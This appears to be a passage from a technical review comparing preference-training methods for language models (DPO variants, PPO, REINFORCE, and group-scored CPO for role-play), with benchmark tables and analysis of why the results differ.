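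| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena Hard | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| DPO with margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 1,497 |
| DPO with weight | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

The three DPO losses scored within 0.3 points of one another on Arena Hard, where the confidence intervals extend nearly 3 points in each direction, and all three scored below the untrained model. Wang and colleagues conclude that weighting works best, but its lead on MT-Bench is small, they used MT-Bench to select checkpoints, and the margin version scored 0.1 higher on AlpacaEval 2.

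The small β probably helps explain why the margin had so little effect. The margin run used a β of 0.001, so the difference between two responses' log-probabilities would have to change by 1,000 to produce an implicit gap of 1, which is unlikely in a short training run. If the gaps stayed near zero, the gradient weights stayed near σ(m), which is 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the three ratings. The strongest preferences would then have had only 1.3 times the influence of the weakest throughout training. Plain DPO used a β of 0.01, so the runs also differed in how freely the model could move away from the reference model.

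REINFORCE scored 85.0, 32 points above the best version of DPO. For each prompt, it sampled four responses from the model being trained and compared each one's reward with the average of the other three, so it used the size of the rewards and learned from the model's current output. The size of the rewards can't explain the whole difference, because PPO also uses it and scored only 58.6. Longer answers may have helped REINFORCE on Arena Hard, but it was also far ahead on AlpacaEval 2 after the correction for length. For general helpfulness, the choice of training algorithm mattered far more than whether DPO had a margin.

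### Scoring role-play replies as a group

Ye and colleagues think the main problem in role-play is scoring each reply in isolation. Their method, Comparative Policy Optimization (CPO), gives a language-model judge all the replies to a prompt together, with instructions to analyse, rank and then score them. GRPO uses these scores as usual, with a penalty for excessive length. In training, the judge was Qwen2.5-72B and each prompt had 16 replies.

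Group scoring raised the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. On 50 dialogue contexts with five replies each, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.58 for Qwen2.5-72B, from 0.44 to 0.69 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.30 to 0.51 for GPT-4o.

The improvement only partly carried over to online training. The table shows CharacterEval averages. "SFT" is the model after supervised fine-tuning on dialogues and stories, before any training on rewards.

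| Model | SFT | GRPO, replies scored separately | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.20 |

For two of the three models, CPO only avoided the slight harm that ordinary GRPO caused. In a human comparison of the 7B models, CPO won 54% of dialogues against GRPO and lost 39%. These percentages correspond to 25 wins and 18 losses, about one standard error from an even split.

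Group scoring had a larger effect on DPO with Qwen2.5-7B. Ye and colleagues trained the same models on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scored replies in each group.

| Model | SFT | DPO, replies scored separately | DPO, replies scored as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.20 | 3.44 | 3.49 |

The Qwen result closely resembles ChARM's. With separate scores, character consistency and attractiveness rose but conversational ability fell from 3.71 to 3.34, leaving the average unchanged. Group scoring kept conversational ability at 3.70. Since DPO doesn't use the size of the scores, the gain must come from choosing better pairs. DPO with group scores also beat CPO's online training on both models, so the large advantage NVIDIA found for online methods doesn't necessarily hold for role-play with a noisy judge.

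These experiments don't show that group scoring beats a trained reward model, because the separate scores came from a prompted general language model. Such a model may rate the same reply 0.8 one time and 0.7 or 0.9 the next. A reward model with a scalar output gives a reply the same score every time and has already been trained on comparisons. A direct test would use a Bradley-Terry model, a margin-trained model and a group judge to choose pairs from the same replies, then run DPO on each set of pairs.

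Another option is to avoid combining a reply's qualities into one number before training. *MOA* (2026) trains role-play models with reinforcement learning on several detailed rubrics at once. It reports consistent improvements over supervised fine-tuning and standard reinforcement learning on two role-play benchmarks, and an 8-billion-parameter model that competes with strong closed models on several dimensions. Separate rubrics could let developers see a trade-off between attractiveness and conversational ability during training, but developers still have to decide how much each quality should count.
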